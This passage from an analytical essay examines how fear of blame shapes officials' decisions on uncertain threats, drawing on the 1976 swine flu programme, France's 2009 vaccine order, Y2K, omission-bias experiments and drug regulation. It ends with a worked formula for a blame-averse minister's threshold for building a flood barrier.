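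Some officials could still be persuaded to support prevention. Gilens and colleagues cite a study of Canadian local politicians by Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas, in which those who thought voters looked beyond the short term were more willing to support long-term investment. This is a correlation, and politicians who favour such investment may simply like to think that voters agree with them. An experiment by Mullin and Hansen gives firmer evidence that publicity matters. When they told some local officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding, those officials became more willing to support repairs, even if this meant a substantial tax rise.

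In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, says that officials who assume voters won't reward them for prevention, or may punish them for it, "are wrong". He adds that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, the project has support from both parties, and officials explain why they need it. Those conditions are hard to meet, because even if the minister explains her barrier well, her opponents decide whether to support it, and they can call it wasteful even if it isn't.

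The legislators are partly right. Politicians who think voters care little about prevention are mistaken about voters' opinions, but Healy and Malhotra's results support the belief that relief wins more votes, because voters can reward only what they know about. The two beliefs also reinforce each other. Officials who expect no credit have little reason to publicise a flood-control project, so voters don't hear of it, and the next election appears to confirm that nobody cares.

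The second premise therefore describes what usually happens at elections, at least for American presidents, but voter indifference explains it poorly. This matters to a minister, who could only accept the loss if voters didn't care about prevention. If they care but don't notice it, she can take them to see the barrier, put its cost to a vote, or show them how high the water would have come without it. Voters do sometimes hold officials responsible for poor preparation, as Arceneaux and Stein found after a large American city flooded shortly before a mayoral election.

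All of this evidence concerns floods, storms, fires and epidemics, which everyone knows will happen somewhere sooner or later. None of the surveys covered a danger that has never occurred and that some experts think never will. The minister also takes a risk by publicising the barrier. To get credit, she has to make sure people know she built it and why, but then they can also blame her for the cost if no flood comes.

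## What happens to leaders who act on a threat that does not appear

The argument's third premise is that voters, rivals and the press punish false alarms. There was a clear false alarm in 1976, when the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an influenza that never spread. The health secretary who inherited the programme asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to find out what had happened. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the decision from official files and interviews with the people who made it.

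### Thirteen cases at an army camp

In January 1976 influenza broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One soldier refused hospitalization, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had caught a swine flu virus. It seemed to have passed from person to person, and hardly anyone under 50 would have antibodies against it. Scientists thought it was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans.

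By March investigators had confirmed thirteen cases at Fort Dix. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, although *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) says only that more than 200 had. Even 500 is under 3% of the 19,000 people at Fort Dix that January (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*). Nobody found the virus spreading between people anywhere else in the world. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, the man who had just become head of the federal infectious-disease institute recalls that most of the illness was reported as mild.

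The CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met on 10 March. Most of them put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but they didn't mention these figures at the meeting and gave them to Neustadt and Fineberg afterwards. None expected a literal repeat of 1918, because doctors now had antibiotics. The government had about two weeks to order a vaccine, because manufacturers grew it in fertilised hens' eggs and would soon slaughter the roosters.

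One adviser, Russell Alexander, suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the disease spread. CDC staff had already rejected this idea because air travellers could carry the virus across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. A senior official also warned David Sencer, the CDC's director, how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat "in the refrigerator".

In a memo to his superiors, Sencer described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and recommended vaccinating everyone, arguing that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the White House budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans. Yet some of the advisers may have thought the virus had a 2% chance of spreading and a separate 2% chance of being severe,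 which gives a 1 in 2,500 chance of both.

The plan was not absurd even at those odds. A 1-in-2,500 chance of a million deaths means an expected loss of 400 lives. The programme's budget was about $137 million, or roughly $340,000 for each of those lives if the vaccine worked perfectly. This calculation leaves out the more likely case of a milder pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg mainly object that Sencer combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject it, when only the first was urgent. The vaccine accounted for about $100 million of the budget, so Alexander's plan would have saved little money if the disease never came, but it would not have exposed millions of people to the side effects.

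### Why President Ford could not refuse

Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that the decision was inevitable once the experts could not rule out a pandemic. He said "you can't face the electorate later" and explain that you did nothing because the chance of a pandemic was only two or five per cent. One of President Gerald Ford's aides called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head" because somebody would leak it if the White House turned it down.

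Ford's advisers thought that acting was risky too. They warned him that if no pandemic came, he would look like an alarmist who had given a lot of people sore arms just before an election, and that if one did come, whatever he had done would not be enough. CDC staff expected much the same for themselves.

This counts against a simple blame asymmetry. These officials did expect blame for a false alarm, as premise 3 predicts, but they expected worse for a missed threat, even one that most experts thought unlikely. They didn't believe anyone would accept uncertainty as an excuse when there had been a written warning and an available vaccine. Their recollections may be self-serving, because people who backed an unsuccessful programme have a reason to say they had no choice. Ford said he preferred to "gamble on the side of caution", and Neustadt and Fineberg accept that he wanted to protect public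 health.

On 24 March Ford met scientists including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the two polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands on the programme, and every hand went up. Mathews had offered to announce it in Ford's place, but Ford did it himself that afternoon, with Salk and Sabin beside him.

### How the programme ended

The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them against lawsuits. Congress provided that protection in August, and vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people died shortly after having their injections at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. Investigators found no link to the vaccine, and Ford and his family had their injections on television. Clinics still vaccinated 2.4 million people that week and 6.4 million in the second week of November.

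That month a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. By 14 December the CDC knew of 54 cases in ten states, 30 of them in recently vaccinated people. Two days later Ford agreed to suspend the programme, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated. The CDC's advisers heard in January that about one vaccinated person in 105,000 had developed the syndrome and one in two million had died of it. Among 40 million people, those rates amount to roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths.

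Some of those people would have fallen ill anyway. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* reports that early data led officials to think the syndrome was about seven times as common among the vaccinated, while Neustadt and Fineberg put it at eleven times. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later review, puts the increase at one extra case per 100,000 people. Sencer and Millar, who helped to run the programme, argue that nobody would have worried about so small a risk during a real pandemic. But no pandemic came, and the government's vaccinations had paralysed people when the disease was not spreading.

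### Who paid for it

Ford lost the presidential election on 2 November, but swine flu was a minor issue in the campaign. The first report of Guillain-Barré syndrome in Minnesota came ten days after the vote, so the reports can't have lost him any votes. His defeat is therefore poor evidence that voters punish false alarms.

At the end of January 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, decided to replace Sencer, partly because Sencer had been in charge for more than ten years and partly because swine flu had weakened his position. The news broke on 7 February during a televised meeting both men were attending, and many people there assumed Califano had sacked him on the spot. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary who had supported the programme, also lost his post, though he might have lost it anyway with the change of party. Sencer's career recovered, and he later ran New York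 City's health department.

The CDC's reputation suffered too. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists trusted, and had now "lost its innocence". When the government proposed a smaller flu programme in 1978, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at it because it came from the same people. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had pressed for immediate vaccination. Decades later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, he still defended his advice but acknowledged that critics had called the whole effort "a fiasco and disaster".

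Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that those critics were mostly doctors, journalists and people in Washington, and that the general public minded much less. If so, the punishment came from the people who decide on appointments and budgets. An appointed official such as Sencer has more to fear from them than from voters.

### The French vaccine order of 2009

In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of another swine flu. This one did spread around the world, but it was milder than governments had feared. Critics soon accused the WHO of alarmism, and some suspected that drug companies had influenced it. Inside Story reports that two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, made a more careful complaint and blamed rigid planning. They argued that shortly before the declaration, the WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic so that a virus no longer had to be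 completely new or cause severe disease.

The WHO asked an outside committee to investigate. Fineberg, who co-wrote the 1976 study, chaired it. In 2011 the committee criticised the WHO for confusing the public about the definition and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret, but found no evidence of misconduct. The WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, won a second term the next year.

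In France, critics focused on the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot. France set out to buy 94 million doses of vaccine from four manufacturers, according to a report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Experts at first expected everyone to need two doses. When one proved to be enough, Bachelot cancelled more than half of the order.

The state still received about 44 million doses. They cost €382.7 million including compensation to the manufacturers, and clinics used only 13.4% of them, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Un rapport accusateur sur la négociation des vaccins*, which summarises the national Court of Auditors' findings. The whole campaign cost about €700 million and vaccinated 5.36 million people. Senator Alain Milon, quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Un pilotage interministériel à revoir*, put the cost at more than €110 a person.

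Bachelot told deputies that she had followed expert advice and the precautionary principle, which is part of the French constitution. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Bachelot fait une piqûre de rappel aux députés*, the only failing she would consider was that she had perhaps not protected people enough from disinformation. This did not satisfy the deputies. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 18* (2010), the record of a hearing that January, notes demands for an investigation from both the opposition Socialists and the New Centre, which was allied to the government.

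The inquiries criticised the way she had bought the vaccine more than the decision to buy it. The Court of Auditors objected that the contracts did not let France adjust the quantity as it learned more, and that the government cancelled too late. A Senate committee blamed the manufacturers for imposing such terms, according to *Rapport d'information du Sénat relatif à la grippe A*, a summary by the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP). A minister could have met these objections and still prepared for the worst.

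Bachelot left the health ministry in a reshuffle in November 2010 but stayed in the cabinet in a different post. When Covid-19 reached France in early 2020, the country did not have enough face masks because later governments had let the stockpile from her time run down. People who had mocked her began to say that she had been right, and in July 2020 she returned to government as culture minister. Opinions of her 2009 decision changed because the next threat was real, not because anyone had learned anything new about the decision itself.

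### The Year 2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that the programs would read 1 January 2000 as a date in 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent years finding and correcting the faults, and very little went wrong when the day came. Common estimates put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion, and the American government alone spent more than $8 billion.

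People still disagree about whether the Year 2000 computer repairs were successful prevention or a response to a false alarm. Programmers found real faults in tests, and some that they missed caused trouble. A ground station processing images from American spy satellites failed for several days, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and South Korea spent much less and also had few problems. But those countries benefited from software that suppliers had corrected for everyone, and they could repair minor faults after the date had passed. The comparison therefore suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but it does not show how much.

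Hardly anyone seems to have suffered for spending money on Y2K repairs. There were plenty of jokes, and "Y2K" became shorthand for hype, but there is no well-known case of a minister or senior official losing office over the spending. John Koskinen, who had coordinated the American government's repairs, later ran the federal tax service. A Senate committee that had overseen the work titled its final report *Crisis Averted*.

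### Whether people stop listening

A false alarm can also do harm by making people ignore the next warning. This gives even a leader who doesn't care about blame a reason not to act too readily.

The clearest evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, when about three-quarters of warnings were false alarms. More people died where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The study controlled for the strength of each tornado and the kind of place it hit. It did not observe whether people took shelter, but the likeliest explanation is that they ignored warnings.

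Other research has found less of an effect. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Cutter surveyed residents of the Carolina coast who had faced two hurricanes in one summer. The first had been a false alarm for many of them, but this made little difference to whether they evacuated for the second. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn asked volunteers to decide whether to salt icy roads, with advice from a computer. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly did not improve them. Telling people the probability of frost helped more.

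Most governments announce precautions less often than forecasters issue tornado warnings, so a single false alarm may do less damage to trust than these figures imply. The evidence from 1976 is thin. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes a lasting effect on people's willingness to seek vaccines. Neustadt and Fineberg, writing soon afterwards, thought the programme might even have helped, since millions of people had heard of flu vaccines for the first time, but they admitted that nobody had good information.

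### When punishment follows

The cost of a false alarm does not explain who gets blamed for it. The Year 2000 repairs cost hundreds of times as much as the swine flu programme, even after adjusting for inflation, yet caused far less anger. Thousands of firms and agencies had each paid for their own repairs, often as part of buying new computers, so there was no single bill to criticise. Bachelot spent much less, but the public could easily picture 38 million unused doses.

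What happens to leaders also depends on whether the precaution hurts anyone. The swine flu programme continued through months of delay, the Pittsburgh scare and the absence of swine flu, but it ended after a few dozen patients developed paralysis and television crews could film them in hospital. The people a precaution saves usually don't know they were saved, and nobody else can identify them, whereas the people it harms can be identified and can sue. By early February 1977 the government had received 104 claims for damages.

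Finally, critics need a particular person to blame. Sencer had written the memo recommending mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, and Bachelot had ordered France's H1N1 vaccines in 2009. No one person could be blamed for the Year 2000 computer repairs, because almost every government and large company had made them. A cautious leader therefore has a reason to act only when others do.

These conditions come from three famous episodes, and people tend to remember the false alarms that somebody made a fuss about. Officials must have bought many unneeded precautions that no journalist wrote about, so the true rate of punishment is probably lower than these cases suggest. Premise 3 therefore holds for some false alarms but not as a general rule. The minister's flood barrier would have a visible price and be publicly tied to her, but it would be unlikely to injure anyone. If the river stayed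 low, she could expect something closer to Bachelot's bad year than to Sencer's dismissal.

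## When inaction is excused and when it is punished

People tend to judge harm from inaction less severely than equal harm from action, which psychologists call omission bias. Many voters would judge a minister more harshly if a dam she had ordered burst than if she had turned down a flood barrier and a flood drowned the same number of people, even if she had understood the risk equally well in both cases.

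Omission bias lends some support to the fourth premise, that people excuse inaction when the evidence was unclear. But it is a separate excuse from uncertainty, and a minister could try both after a flood. People tend to be lenient about inaction even when the person knew exactly what would happen, whereas a minister who pleads uncertainty is saying that she didn't know.

### Pepper in the salad dressing

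In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked 57 students about John, a tennis player about to face a much better opponent in a club final. John knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one version, he recommends the dressing. In another, his opponent orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Either way, the opponent has a bad night and John wins.

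Of the 57 students, 37 (65%) rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated it as more immoral. The result was almost the same (68%) for a story about a witness who lets the police blame the wrong driver, either by lying or by saying nothing. Among students who rated action and inaction differently, the average gap was 28 points on a 100-point scale, although for five of them it was a single point.

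Most of the students who were lenient about John's silence thought it had done less to cause the stomach ache, because his opponent had chosen the dressing himself. After a flood, people can likewise name the river as the cause. Students were less lenient when Spranca and colleagues made John's intentions plainer. In a second experiment, he was about to recommend the dressing and kept quiet only because his opponent ordered it first. Of the 33 students who agreed that he intended the same thing whether he spoke or kept quiet, only 10 thought recommending the dressing was worse, though the question was also worded differently.

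Jamison, Yay and Feldman's *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020) repeated the first experiment with 313 Americans. Each person read only one version of each story, so nobody could compare John's silence with his recommendation. The bias still appeared, at a little under half a standard deviation, so the average person who read about the recommendation condemned John more strongly than about two-thirds of those who read about his silence. People also thought John intended the harm less when he stayed silent, although his thoughts were the same in both versions.

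*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) pools 21 samples and estimates an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide range of uncertainty from 0.14 to 0.77. There are some signs that researchers left weaker results unpublished. The bias was stronger in judgments of morality and blame than in people's own decisions.

People sometimes exploit this leniency. In *The Omission Strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) had pairs of people play a game in which one player, the taker, could take 90 cents of the other player's dollar or let a timer run out. Letting the timer run out was worse for both, because the owner lost the whole dollar and the taker got only 85 cents. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Would Rather Let Bad Things Happen Than Cause Them*, 28% of takers let the timer run out when nobody was judging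 them, but 51% did when a third player could fine them. The third player did punish them less for this than for taking the 90 cents. The game shows people choosing a worse result because they expect others to excuse it, but the takers gave up only five cents, so it doesn't show how much a politician would sacrifice to avoid blame.

### People with a duty to protect others

John has no particular duty to protect his opponent's health, whereas protecting people from floods may be part of a minister's job. *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reports three experiments that varied the relationship between the person who did harm and the victim, such as whether they were friends or strangers. People judged harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions, but the difference was smaller when the role carried more responsibility. Willemsen, Newen and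 Kaspar (2018) cite work by Hamilton and Sanders suggesting that people hold authorities more responsible than those of lower status.

Another of Spranca and colleagues' experiments seems to point the other way. They asked 48 people to imagine being a doctor, a patient or a public health official faced with an infection that had a 20% chance of causing brain damage. A treatment would remove that danger but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. In a second version of each case, they swapped the two percentages. Participants rated treating and doing nothing on a scale from −100 to 100. Averaged over both versions, doing nothing scored 11 points higher than treating for the doctor, 14 for the patient and 23 for the official. The differences between the roles could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the official's duty reduced the bias.

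Most participants still preferred the safer option. Participants favoured doing nothing in 13% of the comparisons where it was more dangerous, but favoured treatment in only 2% of the comparisons where treatment was more dangerous. One participant who preferred to do nothing explained that after treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

The two results may be compatible. Haidt and Baron's participants judged somebody else, while the people in the brain-damage experiment imagined their own decisions. If real officials react similarly, they may feel less responsible for doing nothing than the public will later consider them.

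Voters also seem to care who was responsible for preparing. Tropical Storm Allison flooded Houston in June 2001, a few months before a mayoral election. Arceneaux and Stein (2006), in *Who Is Held Responsible When Disaster Strikes?*, found that residents were willing to punish the mayor for the flood if they believed the city was responsible for preparing for it. This belief depended partly on how badly the flood had hit their neighbourhood and how much they knew about local politics. Gilens and colleagues add that most residents in the survey thought government policy had affected how prepared their neighbourhood was. Some residents may have blamed the mayor for the flood because they already disliked him. He still won re-election in a close runoff.

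*Attributing Blame* (2008), an experiment on Hurricane Katrina, avoids part of that problem by randomly assigning the information each person saw. Malhotra and Kuo asked Americans to rank seven officials by how much blame they deserved for the deaths and damage in New Orleans. Some people saw each official's party, and some saw the official's job. Party labels led people to blame officials of the other party, but people who learned what each official was responsible for made more principled judgments. A clear duty makes it harder for an official to escape blame, though her own party's supporters may still excuse her.

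Voters can also blame an official and still re-elect him. Many Americans thought Ray Nagin, the mayor of New Orleans, had handled Katrina badly, but he won another term in 2006. *Race, Retrospective Voting, and Disasters* (2009) reports that racial identity was a critical factor in how people voted.

### The warning of August 2001

On 6 August 2001 President George W. Bush received an intelligence brief headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". In it, CIA analysts mentioned recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York and suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings. They gave no date or target, and much of their material was several years old. Five weeks later al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the September 11 attacks.

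Bush's approval rating in Gallup polls rose from 51% just before the September 11 attacks to 90% two weeks after them. Hardly anyone outside the government knew then that he had received a written warning, so the rise is weak evidence of whether such a warning removes the excuse for inaction.

A better test came in the spring of 2004, when a national commission on the attacks questioned Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, about the brief on live television. Rice said the brief contained historical information and did not warn of any coming attack inside the country. The White House released the text two days later. In its report that July, the commission said it had found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed the possibility of such an attack again before September 11. But it noted that Bush's daily briefs in 2001 had included more than 40 articles related to bin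 Laden. Bush won re-election in November, and voters who named terrorism as the most important issue supported him by about six to one.

An officeholder may therefore still have a decent excuse for inaction if the warning on record was vague. The August brief also did not ask Bush to approve or reject anything. President Ford was in a more awkward position over swine flu, because doing nothing would have meant rejecting a memo that recommended mass vaccination.

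CIA officers had less excuse for a smaller failure. In early 2000 some of them learned that two al-Qaeda suspects had the means to enter the United States or had already entered. Both men later helped to hijack one of the September 11 planes. Putting their names on a watchlist would have taken almost no effort, but nobody did so until late August 2001. The agency's inspector general later found that 50 to 60 people had read at least one cable about the men's travels. He recommended that a board consider whether to discipline officials over this and other failures, but the director, Porter Goss, declined to set one up.

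The warning about the two men was specific, the duty to pass it on was clear, and putting their names on the list would have taken little effort. Each of these facts should make uncertainty a weaker excuse, and together they make it a very weak one. But dozens of people had read the cables, and none of them had decided to leave the names off.

Voters can be much less forgiving when they know which leader decided not to help. In *Make It Rain?*, a study of American elections from 1970 to 2006, Gasper and Reeves found that voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but reacted far more strongly to what those officials did about it. A president who rejected a governor's request for disaster aid lost votes, and the governor gained them.

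### How blame makes officials too cautious

Drug regulation provides some of the best evidence for the rival thesis, that fear of blame makes officials too cautious. A regulator can err by approving a drug that injures people or by keeping a useful one from patients.

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), complained in 1974 that he could not find any case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a new drug. He said hearings to criticise its approvals had been too frequent to count. Schmidt had an interest in making Congress look unfair, but the imbalance is easy to explain. A patient injured by a drug can testify, and the FDA's approval is on file, whereas a patient who dies for lack of a drug may never have heard of it.

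Regulators can even win praise for withholding approval. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, above all in West Germany. Officials usually get no credit for preventing harm, but President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, because Americans could see what had happened in countries that allowed the drug.

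Unequal blame doesn't prove that the FDA is too strict, since a bad drug can do enormous harm. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat tried to work out the right standard in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work. They calculated that a chance roughly ten times as high would be better for advanced pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly. They did not find the usual standard too strict for every disease, so the over-caution seems to be worst for patients who have the least to lose from a bad drug.

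AIDS patients gave the FDA reason to fear being blamed for delay. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded its headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Some lay on the ground holding cardboard gravestones on which they blamed the FDA for their deaths. Later that month the agency announced a quicker procedure for drugs against life-threatening diseases. Officials had already been working on faster approval, so the protest wasn't the only cause, but it let the public see the people who were dying while they waited for drugs.

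Seismologists and civil protection officials in Italy faced a more painful version of this choice. In early 2009, months of small tremors frightened people in L'Aquila, a city in the mountains east of Rome. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, claimed he could predict earthquakes from radon gas, and the authorities reported him for spreading panic. Shortly before experts met in the city on 31 March to assess the risk, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, told a television interviewer that the tremors were releasing energy and that the situation was favourable. He agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine.

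Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Many residents usually went outdoors after a tremor, and relatives testified that some of the dead had stayed inside that night because of what officials had told them. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

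The prosecution's case was about the officials' reassurances to the public, although newspapers often described this as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. The available evidence could not have justified evacuating a whole city. The officials could still have said that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible, and that going outdoors after a tremor was sensible. Only the conviction of the man who had told people on television not to worry survived the appeals.

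In January 2013, three months after the first verdict, the civil protection department passed on a warning of possible further tremors in Garfagnana, a district of Tuscany. Local mayors told people to leave their homes, and thousands spent a winter night in cars and shelters. No strong earthquake came that night. Both the verdict and a recent tremor may have influenced the mayors, who had good reason to risk complaints about the evacuation rather than a manslaughter charge.

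The threshold for action was even lower in counter-terrorism. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney argued after September 11 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as though it were certain. A nuclear attack would be so terrible that even a 1% chance could justify expensive precautions. But treating that chance as a certainty also justifies almost any response, including a war, with hardly any thought about its downsides.

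The political scientist Moshe Maor studies such cases as "policy over-reaction", meaning policies that do society more harm than good. In a clear example from 2009, Egypt ordered the slaughter of about 300,000 pigs over swine flu, although the disease was spreading between people and Egypt had not yet found a human case. Most of the owners belonged to the country's Christian minority, and many were poor rubbish collectors who fed their pigs on food waste. Rubbish later piled up in the streets of Cairo.

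Maor argues that governments may over-react deliberately, to look decisive or to gain politically. This weakens over-reaction as evidence for the rival thesis, since a politician who wants credit for toughness will behave much like one who fears blame.

### Visible victims and traceable decisions

Officials mostly fear errors that have visible victims and can be traced to a decision. This is why drug regulators fear approving a bad drug, and why AIDS protesters were able to change the regulators' priorities. The table applies these two criteria to four precautions.

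| Precaution | If it was unnecessary | If officials didn't take it and the danger was real | Error officials have more reason to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an ordinary new drug | Patients go without it, and few of them know | Injured patients can point to the approval | Approving the drug |
| Refusing an AIDS drug in 1988 | Dying patients protest outside the FDA | Injured patients can point to the approval | Either |
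| Telling people to sleep outdoors | People spend a cold night outside | Families die, perhaps after officials told them to relax | Failing to warn |
| Building the flood barrier | Taxpayers see the bill | Flood victims ask what the minister knew | Depends on what she turned down |

Omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, has exceptions. People usually can't trace inaction to a decision, so they blame the river or the earthquake. Once an official has rejected a proposal or told people that they are safe, her inaction looks much more like an act.

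The rule is easy to fit to a case whose outcome is already known. The victims of September 11, for example, were highly visible, so to fit the rule one has to say that Bush escaped blame because he had made no particular decision to ignore the threat. To test the rule properly, a researcher would have to rate how visible the victims were and how clear the decision was before learning who was blamed. Blame can also come years later, as it did for Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister whom critics accused of rearming too slowly before the Second World War.

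Voters' expectations may also matter. In one version of Fishman and Klunover's model, voters judge incumbents on how a decision turned out and on what it reveals about their competence. Competent incumbents know the true probability of the disaster, while incompetent ones know only the average. If incompetent incumbents always acted and competent ones acted only on serious threats, voters would take action as a sign of incompetence, so no incumbent would want to act. If incompetent incumbents never acted, voters would take inaction as a sign of incompetence instead. The only stable results are that all incumbents act, whatever they know, or that none do. The fear of looking incompetent can therefore produce either constant over-caution or constant neglect in different places.

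The minister with the one-in-ten flood warning could be excused or punished for waiting, depending on what her officials have sent her. If they have sent only a general note about rising rivers, waiting is fairly safe for her, because flood victims will have no specific decision to blame her for. If they have sent a costed plan for a barrier and she refuses it in writing, the victims' lawyers will eventually find the letter. She would therefore have reason to approve the barrier even if the chance of a flood were one in a thousand and the barrier a waste of money.

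## How much certainty a blame-averse leader demands

Invented numbers can illustrate how far the fear of blame might move a minister's threshold for acting. Nobody has measured political blame precisely enough to supply real figures. The calculation assumes that the minister cares only about minimizing blame.

### A formula for the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the flood is coming. The minister's decision then depends on four other quantities:

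- *F* is the blame she gets for a false alarm.
- *M* is the blame she would get for a missed threat if she had no excuse.
- *e* is the share of *M* that people excuse because the evidence was unclear.
- *u* is the chance that people mistake successful prevention for a false alarm.

If she waits, she gets blame only if the flood comes, so her expected blame is *p*(1 − *e*)*M*. If she builds, she gets blame when the flood was never coming, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. She also gets it when the barrier stops a real flood and people think it was unnecessary, which has a probability of *pu*. Her expected blame for building is therefore (1 − *p* + *pu*)*F*. Building brings less blame than waiting when

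*p* > *F* / [(1 − *u*)*F* + (1 − *e*)*M*]

Suppose people would blame the minister ten times as much for a missed threat as for a false alarm, so that *F* is 1 and *M* is 10. If they accept no excuse and always recognise successful prevention, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so she builds the barrier on her one-in-ten warning. If they excuse 95% of the blame for a missed threat, that blame falls from 10 to 0.5. The threshold rises to 1/1.5, or about 67%, so she waits.

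Hidden success, the subject of Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), raises the threshold further. If everyone mistakes successful prevention for a false alarm, *u* is 1 and the formula gives a threshold of 1/0.5, or 2. No probability can exceed 1, so the minister never builds. Even if she were certain the flood was coming, she would get one unit of blame for building and only half a unit for waiting.

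Now suppose an official puts the warning on record, and the share of blame that people excuse drops from 95% to 20%. The threshold falls to 1/8, or 12.5%, although the river is no more dangerous. The minister would still wait if the chance of a flood were 10%, but she would act if it rose above 12.5%.

The blame asymmetry holds when *F* is larger than (1 − *e*)*M*, the blame left after excuses. With these numbers, it would hold only if people excused more than 90% of the blame for a missed threat. A leader who faces the asymmetry acts only on threats that are more likely than not, even when people can see that prevention succeeded.

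### Acting too late and too early

How likely a threat must be before the country should act depends on the harm and the cost of preventing it, regardless of who gets the blame. If the flood would do £100 billion of damage instead of £20 billion, a £1 billion barrier is worth building whenever the chance of a flood is above 1%.

| Situation | *M* (with *F* = 1) | *e* | *u* | Minister's threshold | Compared with 1% |
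|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No excuse, visible success | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9% | Waits too long |
| Strong excuse, visible success | 10 | 0.95 | 0 | 67% | Waits much too long |
| Strong excuse, hidden success | 10 | 0.95 | 1 | Above 100% | Never acts |
| Warning on record, hidden success | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 12.5% | Waits too long |
| Extreme blame for a missed threat | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | Acts too soon |

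Even if the minister would have no excuse for failing to prevent a flood, and voters could see when the barrier had worked, she would wait until the chance of a flood reached about 9%. Building is justified at 1%, because the flood would do a hundred times as much harm as the barrier costs. But she expects only ten times as much blame for a flood as for an unneeded barrier, and she would act at 1% only if she expected 99 times as much. An elected politician may rarely expect that, since voters can remove her from office only once.

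With *M* at 1,000, she builds against a flood that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, which is over-caution. Drug regulators who fear one injured patient more than many untreated ones are in a similar position. President Ford's swine flu decision gives some idea of how much blame it might take to make a leader act on a small chance. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, the low end of most advisers' estimates, a leader who thought only of blame and expected no excuse would act only if missing a pandemic would bring him at least 49 times as much blame as a false alarm. Ford had other motives too, so we can't infer from his decision how much he feared blame.

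Voters may encourage over-caution. *Preferences for Prevention* (2023) reports an experiment in which people assumed that expensive problems have expensive solutions, and attributes some public support for inefficient prevention spending to this assumption. If the minister's voters think the same way, a more frightening flood could raise *M* and also lower *F*, by making them more willing to forgive a large bill.

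### Excuses that wear out

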